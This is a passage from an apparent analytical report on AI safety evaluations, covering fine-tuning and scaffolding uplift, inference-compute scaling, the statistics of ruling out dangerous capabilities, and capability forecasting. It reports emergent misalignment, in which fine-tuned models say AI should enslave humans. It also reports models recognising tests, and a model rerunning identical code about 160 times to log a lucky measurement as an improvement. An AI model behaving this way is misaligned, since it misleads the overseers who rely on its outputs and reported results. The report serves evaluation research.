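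In computer intrusion, the extra training barely helped, and no model got through the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues attributed most failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too soon, which the model's earlier training was already meant to correct. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's safety advisers judged the fine-tuned versions below High in both fields.

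This is good evidence that later gains have limits, because the attackers in the experiment had OpenAI's own training methods. A model that has already had extensive post-training may have less left to gain than the models of 2023. But the study used simple tools and fairly small training datasets, and Wallace and colleagues accept that they may have fallen short of the true maximum. Weaker attackers can also improve a model's capabilities. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) describes an intrusion agent that solved 58% of its test problems at the start and significantly more after its builders used just eight hours of computing on one advanced chip to improve and run it.

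### When behaviour changes and ability does not

Fine-tuning can also change what a model tends to do. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw the answer didn't mention. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests.

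The researchers then asked the fine-tuned GPT-4o eight open-ended questions unrelated to security, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second model graded the answers for harmfulness. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, and the effect almost disappeared in weaker models. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

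In control experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the answers matters more than the code itself. They also describe ways to reduce the effect, such as mixing harmless examples into the training data or training briefly on them afterwards.

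Emergent misalignment changes a model's disposition rather than its ability. GPT-4o could have produced such answers before, but fine-tuning made it do so without being asked. A plan that tracks only ability will therefore miss the change. The capability *c* stays the same, so the required safeguards *T* also stay the same and the gap *G* remains zero, even though the model has become less safe to use.

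A test of refusals might miss the change as well, because the insecure-code models still refused most openly harmful requests. Some versions misbehaved only when a particular word appeared in the user's message. Inspecting the training data might not reveal the change either. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes models that became misaligned after training only on number sequences generated by a misaligned model, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

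It is unclear how much harm this would do in practice. Betley and colleagues warn that their questions may not predict it, and most of the training sets in this research are artificial. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven across questions, so a short list of questions could overstate or understate the rate. The practical lesson is only that a gap analysis needs a separate row for behaviour after fine-tuning.

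### Better tools and prompting

An agent depends on the software around the model, called a scaffold or harness, which supplies instructions and tools, keeps notes and controls when the model can try again. A better scaffold can let the model complete more tasks with the knowledge it already has, without changing its weights.

Studies disagree about how much a harness adds. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which covers eight models and four harnesses on many benchmarks, finds that the choice of model affects scores 5.2 times as much as the choice of harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a similar result from the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, where scores differed by 4.9 points across five harnesses and by 16.8 across twelve models. But on Claw-SWE-Bench, a programming benchmark cited in *Doc2Harness* (2026), the harness shifted scores by 27.4 points and the model by 29.4.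 The answer may depend on whether the comparison includes any poor harnesses. Small gains may also be noise, since ten identical reruns of one model in one harness can differ by 2 to 6 points.

New models may also improve old ones, which is more troubling for a risk plan. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports an experiment in which models wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. Its own scaffold raised its score by 0.17, where 1 is perfect, and scaffolds by stronger models raised it by as much as 0.31. Some of the best scaffolds exploited regularities in the benchmark, which real tasks may not offer. But if the pattern holds, a model that passed its tests this year could become more capable next year because a newer model can write a better scaffold for it.

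### More computing at run time

A model can also do more if its user lets it work longer, because the extra computing allows more planning, checking and attempts. Testers measure this computing in tokens and normally limit it to control costs.

The best measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In its March 2026 paper, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular gave models far larger token budgets than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

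In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million, enough to cross a threshold in a safety plan. The number of tokens increases 25-fold, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about five percentage points. If computing became half as expensive, an attacker with the same money would gain those five points even if the model hadn't changed.

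McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, extended the work to 12 models and seven benchmarks. They raised the token limits, had each model summarise its earlier work when it ran out of room, and let it submit more than one answer. Each model made five attempts at every task under each set of conditions. The gains from going beyond the usual budget varied a great deal:

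| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

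The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The figures for computer tasks and software repair are low partly because the usual limits were already generous. On 71 separate computer-intrusion tasks, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at 50 million tokens.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, estimates the longest intrusion task that a model can finish 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best models, this rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. No model completed another AISI test, a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that none could. Even 100 million may be too few. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos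 Preview's cyber capabilities* found that Anthropic's model was still making progress at that limit, although a later version levelled off before it.

AISI finds that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work. An intruder usually learns at once whether a step has succeeded, and models in the intrusion tests were also told when they had solved a task. Biology provides less of this feedback. When Wallace and colleagues had many copies of gpt-oss vote on biology questions, the scores did not improve. Measurements of intrusion ability may therefore go out of date faster than measurements of biological knowledge.

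### Public weights and served models

Most leading models run on their developer's computers, and users reach them over the internet. This gives the developer some control over a model after release, which it gives up if it publishes the weights.

| Change after release | Served model | Public weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning by others | The developer can refuse it or screen the data | Anyone with the hardware can do it privately |
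| New tools and prompts | The developer can watch for misuse and suspend accounts | The developer sees nothing |
| More computing | The developer can set limits | Only the user's budget sets a limit |
| A new safeguard | It can reach every user at once | Users can decline it or remove it |

If OpenAI discovered that gpt-oss was more dangerous than it had thought, it could not recall the copies people had downloaded. The target for an open model must therefore cover everything people may do with it over its lifetime. OpenAI accepts in its gpt-oss model card that testing before such a release should include the ways an attacker could feasibly modify the model.

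OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss partly on the grounds that other open models already scored at or near its level on most biology tests. Wallace and colleagues warn that, under this reasoning, a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each adds only a little to what is already public. A gap analysis avoids this problem only if its threshold is an absolute level of ability.

Control over a served model is also incomplete. A user may split a harmful project into requests that look innocent, and screening fine-tuning data may fail, as the work on emergent misalignment shows. Thieves could also copy the model's weights, which would in effect make it an open model. For that reason, *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* argues that risk assessments should account for later improvements to stolen or leaked models as well as open ones.

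### What should trigger a new test

A large developer could afford to repeat some tests after every update. AISI's intrusion runs cost about $10 each on average at the 50-million-token limit, so five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550. Repeating the gpt-oss study would be harder to afford, since it assumed an attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

The harder problem is that the developer does not make all the changes, or even know of them. It cannot test every scaffold that its customers build. Davidson and colleagues recommended testing with the best techniques available, treating the result as a lower bound, and adding a safety buffer by acting before the model reaches a dangerous level of ability. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, under which a model passed a task if it succeeded 10% of the time, and passing half the tasks triggered the alarm.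 They add that a developer may need a smaller buffer if it monitors how people use its model, which is possible only for served models.

In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) say that frontier safety frameworks schedule new assessments around training events. Reassessing only then catches further training by the developer but misses a rewritten scaffold. In their example, a coding agent writes itself a tool for isolating tests, then uses it to check repairs it could not check before. They expect the fixed weights to eventually limit the agent's improvement, but it could improve a good deal before then. This is still a hypothesis, since they proposed an experiment that would vary only the scaffold but did not run it.

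Some frameworks are vague even about testing during training. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company 0% for evaluation frequency because the company's framework never ties testing to growth in effective computing power. The company gets 25% for its treatment of capability gains after training, for which it promised little more than to "incorporate this uncertainty into our assessments".

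A fuller list of triggers for retesting would include any fine-tuning, a major new tool and a large rise in the computing that users can afford. Outside changes are often unannounced, so a developer also needs to retest on a regular schedule, and the right interval is uncertain. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of intrusion task the best models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two models released since then have exceeded even that trend.

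## Can testing show that a dangerous capability is absent?

A model that breaks into a computer during a test can clearly do so, but one that fails may either lack the ability or have it without showing it, because the testers were unlucky, wrote a poor prompt, picked the wrong task or stopped too early. This is a problem for gap analysis. A developer usually wants to show that its model is below a threshold, so that its present safeguards are enough, and the evidence for that is mostly the model's failures in tests.

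### How many failures it takes

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who have seen *n* failures and no successes can ask how high *p* could be before such a run became very unlikely. If "very unlikely" means 5%, they solve (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and get

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

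This is the 95% upper bound on the success rate, and for large *n* it is roughly 3/*n*.

| Failures in a row | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Ruling out a 1% success rate therefore takes 299 failures in a row. McFadyen and colleagues could have seen at most five failures on any one task under one set of conditions, and five failures are compatible with a model that succeeds almost half the time. At AISI's average of about $10 for an intrusion run, 299 attempts would cost about $3,000 for one task and about $212,000 for all 71 of its tasks, which a leading developer can afford. But if one attempt succeeds, the testers need 473 attempts in total to rule out a 1% success rate.

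Attackers can retry, so even a 1% success rate can be dangerous. At that rate, someone who makes 299 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. This matters most for computer intrusion, where an attempt takes little time or effort. In biology, a failed attempt can waste weeks of laboratory work, so a low success rate offers more protection.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi turn this reasoning into a general test in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The developer names a threshold rate, runs independent trials and counts the successes. It may call the capability absent, meaning rarer than the threshold, only if a count that low would be unlikely at the threshold rate. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied the test to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings rested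 on too few trials to support the policy claims made for them.

They also calculate a test's power, or its chance of clearing a model whose true success rate is below the threshold. Power can be low even in a large test. With a 1% threshold, a model with a true success rate of 0.1% has only a 74% chance of failing all 299 attempts and so being cleared. One remedy is to check the evidence after each trial and stop once it is strong enough either way. According to Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, this needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

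Testing for several dangerous capabilities requires more trials of each one. If a developer tests ten capabilities, each with a 5% risk of a false all-clear, the risk of at least one false all-clear can reach 40%. The simplest correction that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of capabilities. The developer then needs to see the model fail 528 times in a row for each capability, instead of 299.

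### What the upper bound leaves out

These figures apply only to the tasks the testers chose, attempted with the prompts, tools and computing power they supplied. The formula also assumes that each attempt could have turned out differently. If a model fails because its software lacks a necessary tool, the 299th failure has the same cause as the first and adds no information. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on a biology test because it refused to answer, and more attempts would only have made that misleading score look more precise.

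Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an example from computer security. In one benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, flaws that let a program write data outside the memory reserved for it. When other researchers gave the same model a better scaffold, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. A larger sample under the original conditions would only have increased confidence in a success rate near 5%.

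Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that a test score is an inference, not a direct measurement. It depends on a theory, often unstated, of what being capable means, and they show that reported performance can change a good deal with the evaluator's assumptions. For a dangerous capability, the most important assumption is that the model used its full ability under good conditions. Models also increasingly recognise tests, as *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports of recent Claude models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that allow people to oversee AI systems are weakening.

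### The assumptions behind a negative result

*Declare and Justify*, a companion paper by Barnett and Thiergart (2024), sets out what must hold before a test that finds no dangerous capability can justify confidence that a model is safe. It lists three assumptions for a model that already exists. The examples below are invented.

| Assumption | How it could fail for computer intrusion |
|---|---|
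| Testers have considered every relevant threat | They test attacks on software, but nobody tests whether the model can talk an employee into giving up a password |
| A model that fails the test task would also fail at the real one | The test requires writing a new attack program, but a real intruder could buy one |
| Testers have drawn out the model's full ability | A criminal group builds a better scaffold than the testers did |

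The requirement for a complete threat model, an account of who could cause harm and by what route, is the hardest to check. Omitting a threat causes no failed test or other warning, so a gap analysis can miss a capability that nobody listed. Barnett and Thiergart think developers could justify assuming the model is complete for human misuse, because testers need only find the routes that attackers would find, though this is still difficult if the attacker is a well-resourced state. They think the assumption may be much harder to justify for an AI system that acts on its own, since it might notice a route that humans do not, and they consider it infeasible to justify for future systems of that kind.

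Developers who use current tests to judge future models rely on seven more assumptions. Most concern precursors, which are easier abilities that should appear before the dangerous one. For instance, a model will probably manage basic programming before it can write complex code with a hidden backdoor. The distance between the two abilities is the safety buffer, if testers notice the precursor in time.

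The buffer has to be longer than the interval between tests. If the dangerous ability follows its precursor by four months and the developer tests every six, both may appear between two tests. There may also be no buffer, because one improvement in training could produce both abilities at once, or a model could gain the dangerous ability without first developing the expected precursor. Barnett and Thiergart say that nobody can yet predict the size of the buffer or be sure that it exists, though *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models how testing could give early warning.

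They want regulators to make developers publish and justify these assumptions and have outside experts review them. Developers have rarely given such justifications. The forum post *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* says that developers usually do not explain why results that often look strong indicate safety, especially for biology and hacking.

Barnett and Thiergart are right that a test cannot prove an upper limit on a model's ability, but a failure to find a dangerous capability is still evidence that a plan can use. For misuse, testers only have to get more out of the model than attackers could. OpenAI tried to do that with gpt-oss by using its own training methods, and a failure under those conditions is much stronger evidence than a failure in a quick test with a standard prompt.

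### When models outgrow the test

Even a well-run test stops being useful once models score near the maximum, a problem researchers call saturation. A low score on an easy biology test is reassuring, because a model that cannot answer basic questions is unlikely to help much with a weapon. Answering questions is much easier than making a weapon, so a high score doesn't show that the model is dangerous, but it does remove the reassurance, and the developer then needs a harder test.

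This can happen quickly. According to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, models reached human level on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, within a year of its release in 2023. LAB-Bench, a collection of biology tasks, came out in July 2024, and by September OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75% on its questions about correcting laboratory instructions, against about 79% for human experts with internet access.

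By 2026, models had begun to saturate the tests that developers used for safety decisions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a set of automated research tasks that the company had used to rule out an imminent, dramatic speedup of AI research by AI. On one task, the model made the code for training a small language model run about 52 times faster, when a fourfold gain represented four to eight hours of human work. Anthropic concluded that the tasks no longer provided evidence that its models were below the threshold for such a speedup.

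Anthropic also combined hundreds of benchmarks into one index of ability. Few of them were hard enough to place Mythos Preview precisely, so its score was very uncertain. The index suggested that the company's models were now improving between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on which earlier model was taken as the start of the change. Most of this range was above Anthropic's threshold, which was a doubling of progress caused by AI.

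Anthropic nevertheless judged that Mythos Preview was below the threshold, mainly because staff who used it every day did not find it close to replacing senior researchers. The company also interviewed the people behind the recent advances, who said AI had given them little significant help, but it could not publish the details. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic acknowledged that its capability assessments "increasingly rely on subjective judgments rather than easy-to-interpret empirical results".

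Staff who work with a model all day may notice weaknesses that no benchmark covers. In one case, Mythos Preview reran identical code about 160 times, trying to get a lucky measurement that it could record as an improvement. Anthropic had employees working on such faults for months and did not think better elicitation would generally fix them, which answers part of Barnett and Thiergart's objection. But outsiders cannot easily check the staff's impressions, and the staff work for the company that wants to use the model.

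The same problem appeared in biology. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In September, it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from later that month, relies on observed weaknesses. The model had not improved on several faults that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. This kind of argument is better than reporting only that a model failed a test, because it identifies what the model is missing, but it holds only until someone fixes the faults.

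### The grey zone

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the safety policy that Anthropic adopted in February 2026, describes a "grey zone" in which a developer cannot make a good case that the risk is low but also lacks evidence that would convince most people that it is high. He had once expected evaluations to reveal a fairly clear line between the two. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk from biological misuse was low. More than nine months later, after a good deal of research, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

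The developer knows only a range for the model's capability, *c*, and the threshold lies within that range. In the earlier example, the gap *G* is then either 0 or 2, and the developer cannot tell from the tests which it is. A project manager cannot sensibly average the two and plan to close a gap of 1.

The developer can avoid the problem by assuming the capability is present and raising its safeguards to the higher level. Anthropic does this for known biological weapons, treating its models as having crossed the threshold even though it finds it hard to be confident either way. But this is practical only if the stronger safeguards exist and the company can afford them. Karnofsky thought that some protections in Anthropic's earlier policy, such as security against state-backed thieves, could not be achieved in time without pausing development, possibly for years.

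Barnett and Thiergart would stop development if a developer could not justify its assumptions. Karnofsky opposes committing one company to such a pause in advance, partly because competitors would continue and partly because a pause without convincing evidence could look like crying wolf. They largely agree about how little the tests establish, so better statistics alone would not settle their dispute, which is about who should bear the burden of proof. Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is defending a change that loosened its commitments, but he also gives an insider's reason to distrust the old arrangement. He says that when crossing a threshold could force a company to pause, its staff feel enormous pressure to find that the model has not crossed it.

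### Narrowing the uncertainty

The grey zone can shrink. Developers can set harder tasks, measure how much a model helps real people, and let outsiders check the results.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes a harder task, in which PhD biologists had up to 16 hours to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 participants who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for the ten who used the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's threshold for concern was fewer than 1.8. Scores on this test could still improve, unlike scores on a saturated quiz. But the groups were small, and the average with an even older model, Opus 4.5, was 5.6 in a trial with slightly different conditions, so part of the variation may be noise.

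Writing a procedure is also easier than carrying it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of novices doing the physical work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to leading AI models and the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes.

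Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant (*P* = 0.759). More people with AI succeeded at growing cells, 68.8% against 55.3%, but this could also have been chance (*P* = 0.059). The researchers pooled the results in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

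The trial is good evidence that a mid-2025 model could not turn most novices into competent virologists in two months, but much weaker evidence that the models gave no help. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group to finish the core tasks. Far fewer did, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

Other features of the trial could have made the risk look smaller or larger than it is. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for the model to examine. More skilled users might have got more help from the same models. But the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and simplified some of the work, whereas an attacker would have to obtain the materials and carry out the whole project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst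 case, or of what people could do with later models and better tools.

Trial results can also go out of date. OpenAI released GPT-5 while the trial was still running, and the results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session. They set a baseline for mid-2025 models but cannot provide an upper bound for the models of late 2026. A new trial could provide one for the models it used, but those models might also be out of date by the time the results were published.

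Trials on a computer are faster, and their results can differ greatly. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% across a range of biology benchmarks, although it made no clear difference on one test with long answers. This result and Hong's can both be correct, because AI may help a novice answer a question about a procedure without providing the practical skill to carry it out. Participants in both groups of Hong's trial rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

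Outside testers leave a company less room to interpret its own results, but they also lack enough hard tests. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June and was "not able to upper-bound the capabilities" of the model. It still used past trends and a little information from Anthropic to judge that the model probably could not automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

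When METR assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It also ran a few tests of its own over ten working days of access. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final text. In its November summary on Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. This judgment also relied partly on information from Anthropic.

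## How well have dangerous capabilities been forecast?

If forecasts were reliable, sudden capability gains would matter much less, because a developer could raise its target before they arrived. Forecasters have been right about the direction of overall progress but mostly wrong about its speed. Their predictions for particular abilities have ranged from nearly exact to off by years. There is no track record for predicting dangers that nobody has named.

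### The general trend

Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, argue that institutions should plan for AI capabilities to keep rising. They gave groups of coding agents a research topic, access to papers and tools, and an instruction to keep making progress. Within weeks the agents had written more notes, drafts and proofs than the two researchers could review in months. Gusev and Bernal Neira think institutions should have expected this, because since 2019 newer models have overcome measured limitations within months, and researchers have measured that trend too. A safeguard designed around today's models will take effect after newer ones have replaced them. They therefore advise institutions to decide now how they would respond to specific capabilities, and to revisit those decisions as models improve. They accept that ability is uneven across tasks and that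 the trend could stop.

Much of this advice depends only on the direction of the trend, but a target with a date also depends on its speed, which most forecasters have underestimated. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. The company leaders could see unreleased models, but they also had a commercial reason to promise a lot, so one good period is a weak basis for adopting their forecasts.

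Revenue is only a rough sign of ability, but it shows how a trend can look steady while it speeds up. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that the revenue of the leading companies looks close to a straight line on a logarithmic chart, which would mean steady exponential growth. But it grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. This is partly because Anthropic was growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so Anthropic's share of the total kept rising. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold. Their total grows 4.1-fold in the first year and 4.9-fold in the second, although neither company's growth rate has changed. Overall AI progress could accelerate in the same way if a fast-improving technique came to account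 for more of it.

Long-range forecasts have moved so much that they are of little use for setting dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, describes two successive surveys of AI researchers in which the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047. Rewording the question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. Few of the field's forecasts have reached their target dates, so it is also hard to tell which methods are reliable. Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to choose scenarios to prepare for, as defence planners prepare for a war they think unlikely.

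Shorter forecasts are easier to check. The State of AI Report, an annual review, made 69 predictions between 2018 and 2025, most of them for the following year, and later graded 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. The predictions covered all kinds of events in AI, but a plan that depended on any one of them would have had about a one in three chance of relying on a wrong prediction.

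Fitting a curve to past results still requires judgement. METR found that the length of software tasks that models complete half the time doubled about every seven months from 2019. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve, rather than an exponential, to the 15 leading models in METR's data. Their curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, which would mean that growth was already slowing. They reported a much smaller average squared error for their curve than for METR's, 27 against 340, but said that the two were not directly comparable. The measure uses raw task length, so a few recent models with long tasks dominate it, whereas METR fitted the logarithm of task length. Ge and colleagues aimed to show how fragile such forecasts are, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible.

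Two months later, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested several curves by how well each predicted data not used to fit it. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. The early plateau now looks wrong, but the forecast does depend heavily on the choice of curve. A planner in February 2026 could have fitted the same points with a curve that flattened within a year or with one that more than tripled. For a target a year ahead, the record supports assuming that models will improve, probably by more than most forecasters expect, but it does not provide a reliable multiplier.

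### Particular abilities

Forecasts of test scores have sometimes been very good. Epoch AI compared a survey's predictions for 2025 with the results and found that the median forecast was about right on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the best model scored 40.7%. On OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks, the median forecast of 60% was too low, as models reached 72.6%.

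The clear exception was Cybench, a set of computer-intrusion problems, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. One miss does not show that dangerous abilities are harder to predict than others. But a developer that averaged the survey's errors would have judged the forecasters reliable while underestimating the ability most relevant to its safeguards.

AISI's revision of its doubling time for intrusion tasks, from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 three months later, shows how quickly a year-ahead target can go out of date. Over 12 months, the first rate multiplies task length by

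2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8,

and the second by

2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9.

A team that set its target in November would have planned for tasks less than half as long as those implied by the estimate three months later.

The largest known miss is in biology. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about accidental or deliberate human-caused epidemics. The median expert put the yearly chance of one that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, or 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most forecasters did not expect a model to do so before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, before the Institute published the study.

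A developer that planned around these experts' forecast would have been about five years late. By the median expert's figures, the yearly risk was already five times the baseline. The experts also thought that safeguards on models and screening of synthetic DNA orders could bring the risk back down to 0.4%, so they identified a gap that a plan could close but were wrong about when it would appear.

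However, the experts mispredicted a test score, and Hong's trial found no clear advantage for novices who used AI in a real laboratory. The experts may have been wrong about both when a model would pass the test and how much passing it would add to the risk. A year-ahead target that uses such a test as its threshold needs a forecast of the score and evidence of how the score relates to performance in a laboratory. In 2025 the forecast was badly wrong, and there was hardly any evidence of that relationship.

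### Calculating forecasts from data

Statistical methods might forecast capabilities better than opinion does. So far, researchers have tried predicting from smaller models only for harmless capabilities, but two other proposals directly address dangerous ones.

One estimates how often a model will do something rare. A developer may try a few thousand requests before release, while users will send billions. Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, begin by estimating, for each test request, the probability *p* that the model responds with the harmful behaviour. For most requests *p* is tiny, so the risk comes mainly from the few with the highest values. The researchers convert each *p* into a score,

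*ψ* = −log(−log *p*),

and look at the share of requests that exceed each score. Near the top of the range, the logarithm of that share falls along a nearly straight line. Extending the line gives an estimate of the worst request in a much larger set. Jones and colleagues found that this could predict behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis across up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested. A developer that tried 1,000 requests could therefore estimate the worst case among a million.

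Any error in the slope of the line has a larger effect the further the forecast extends. The calculation also assumes that users will send the same kinds of requests to the same model as the testers did. It can help a developer decide how strong a filter this month's release needs, but it can't predict when a later model will gain an ability that this month's model lacks.

The other proposal concerns uplift, which Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define as a ratio,

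*U* = (performance with AI) / (performance without AI).

Because human trials are slow, they suggest estimating *U* from benchmark scores, which are cheap to collect:

*U* ~ *β*₁*BM*₁ + *β*₂*BM*₂ + … + *β*ₙ*BM*ₙ.

Each *BM* is a model's score on one benchmark, and each *β* measures how strongly that score was associated with uplift in past trials. Developers would run human trials only as spot checks and on models whose predicted uplift exceeded a set threshold.

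Vaccaro and colleagues fitted no such model, so the method has no error rate yet. Their list of past studies suggests that a good fit would be difficult. It contains nine public entries on harmful tasks, which range from planning an attack to solving cybersecurity problems, and several entries report no ratio. Anthropic's ratios for reconstructing a virus rose from 1.32 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 1.82 with Opus 4 and 1.97 with Opus 4.5. A forecast needs this kind of series, but this one has only three points. For drafting plans to acquire a biological weapon, Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a ratio of 2.1, and a later trial of the same model gave 1.5. If two trials of one model differ that much, a formula fitted to such trials cannot reliably distinguish a real rise over the next year from noise.

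### A threshold met in advance

A forecast can also be grounds for declaring a threshold met. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the threshold requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling of the pace of progress. Automated research, as opposed to more staff or computing, must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

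The day before, Anthropic had written that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold. Zinner points out that these statements don't conflict, because the filing concerns the progress Anthropic expects from its research as a whole, while the earlier judgement covers only Mythos 5.2.

Acting on expectation makes sense because faster research shows up in benchmark scores only after it has happened. In its first filing, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had happened to it before.

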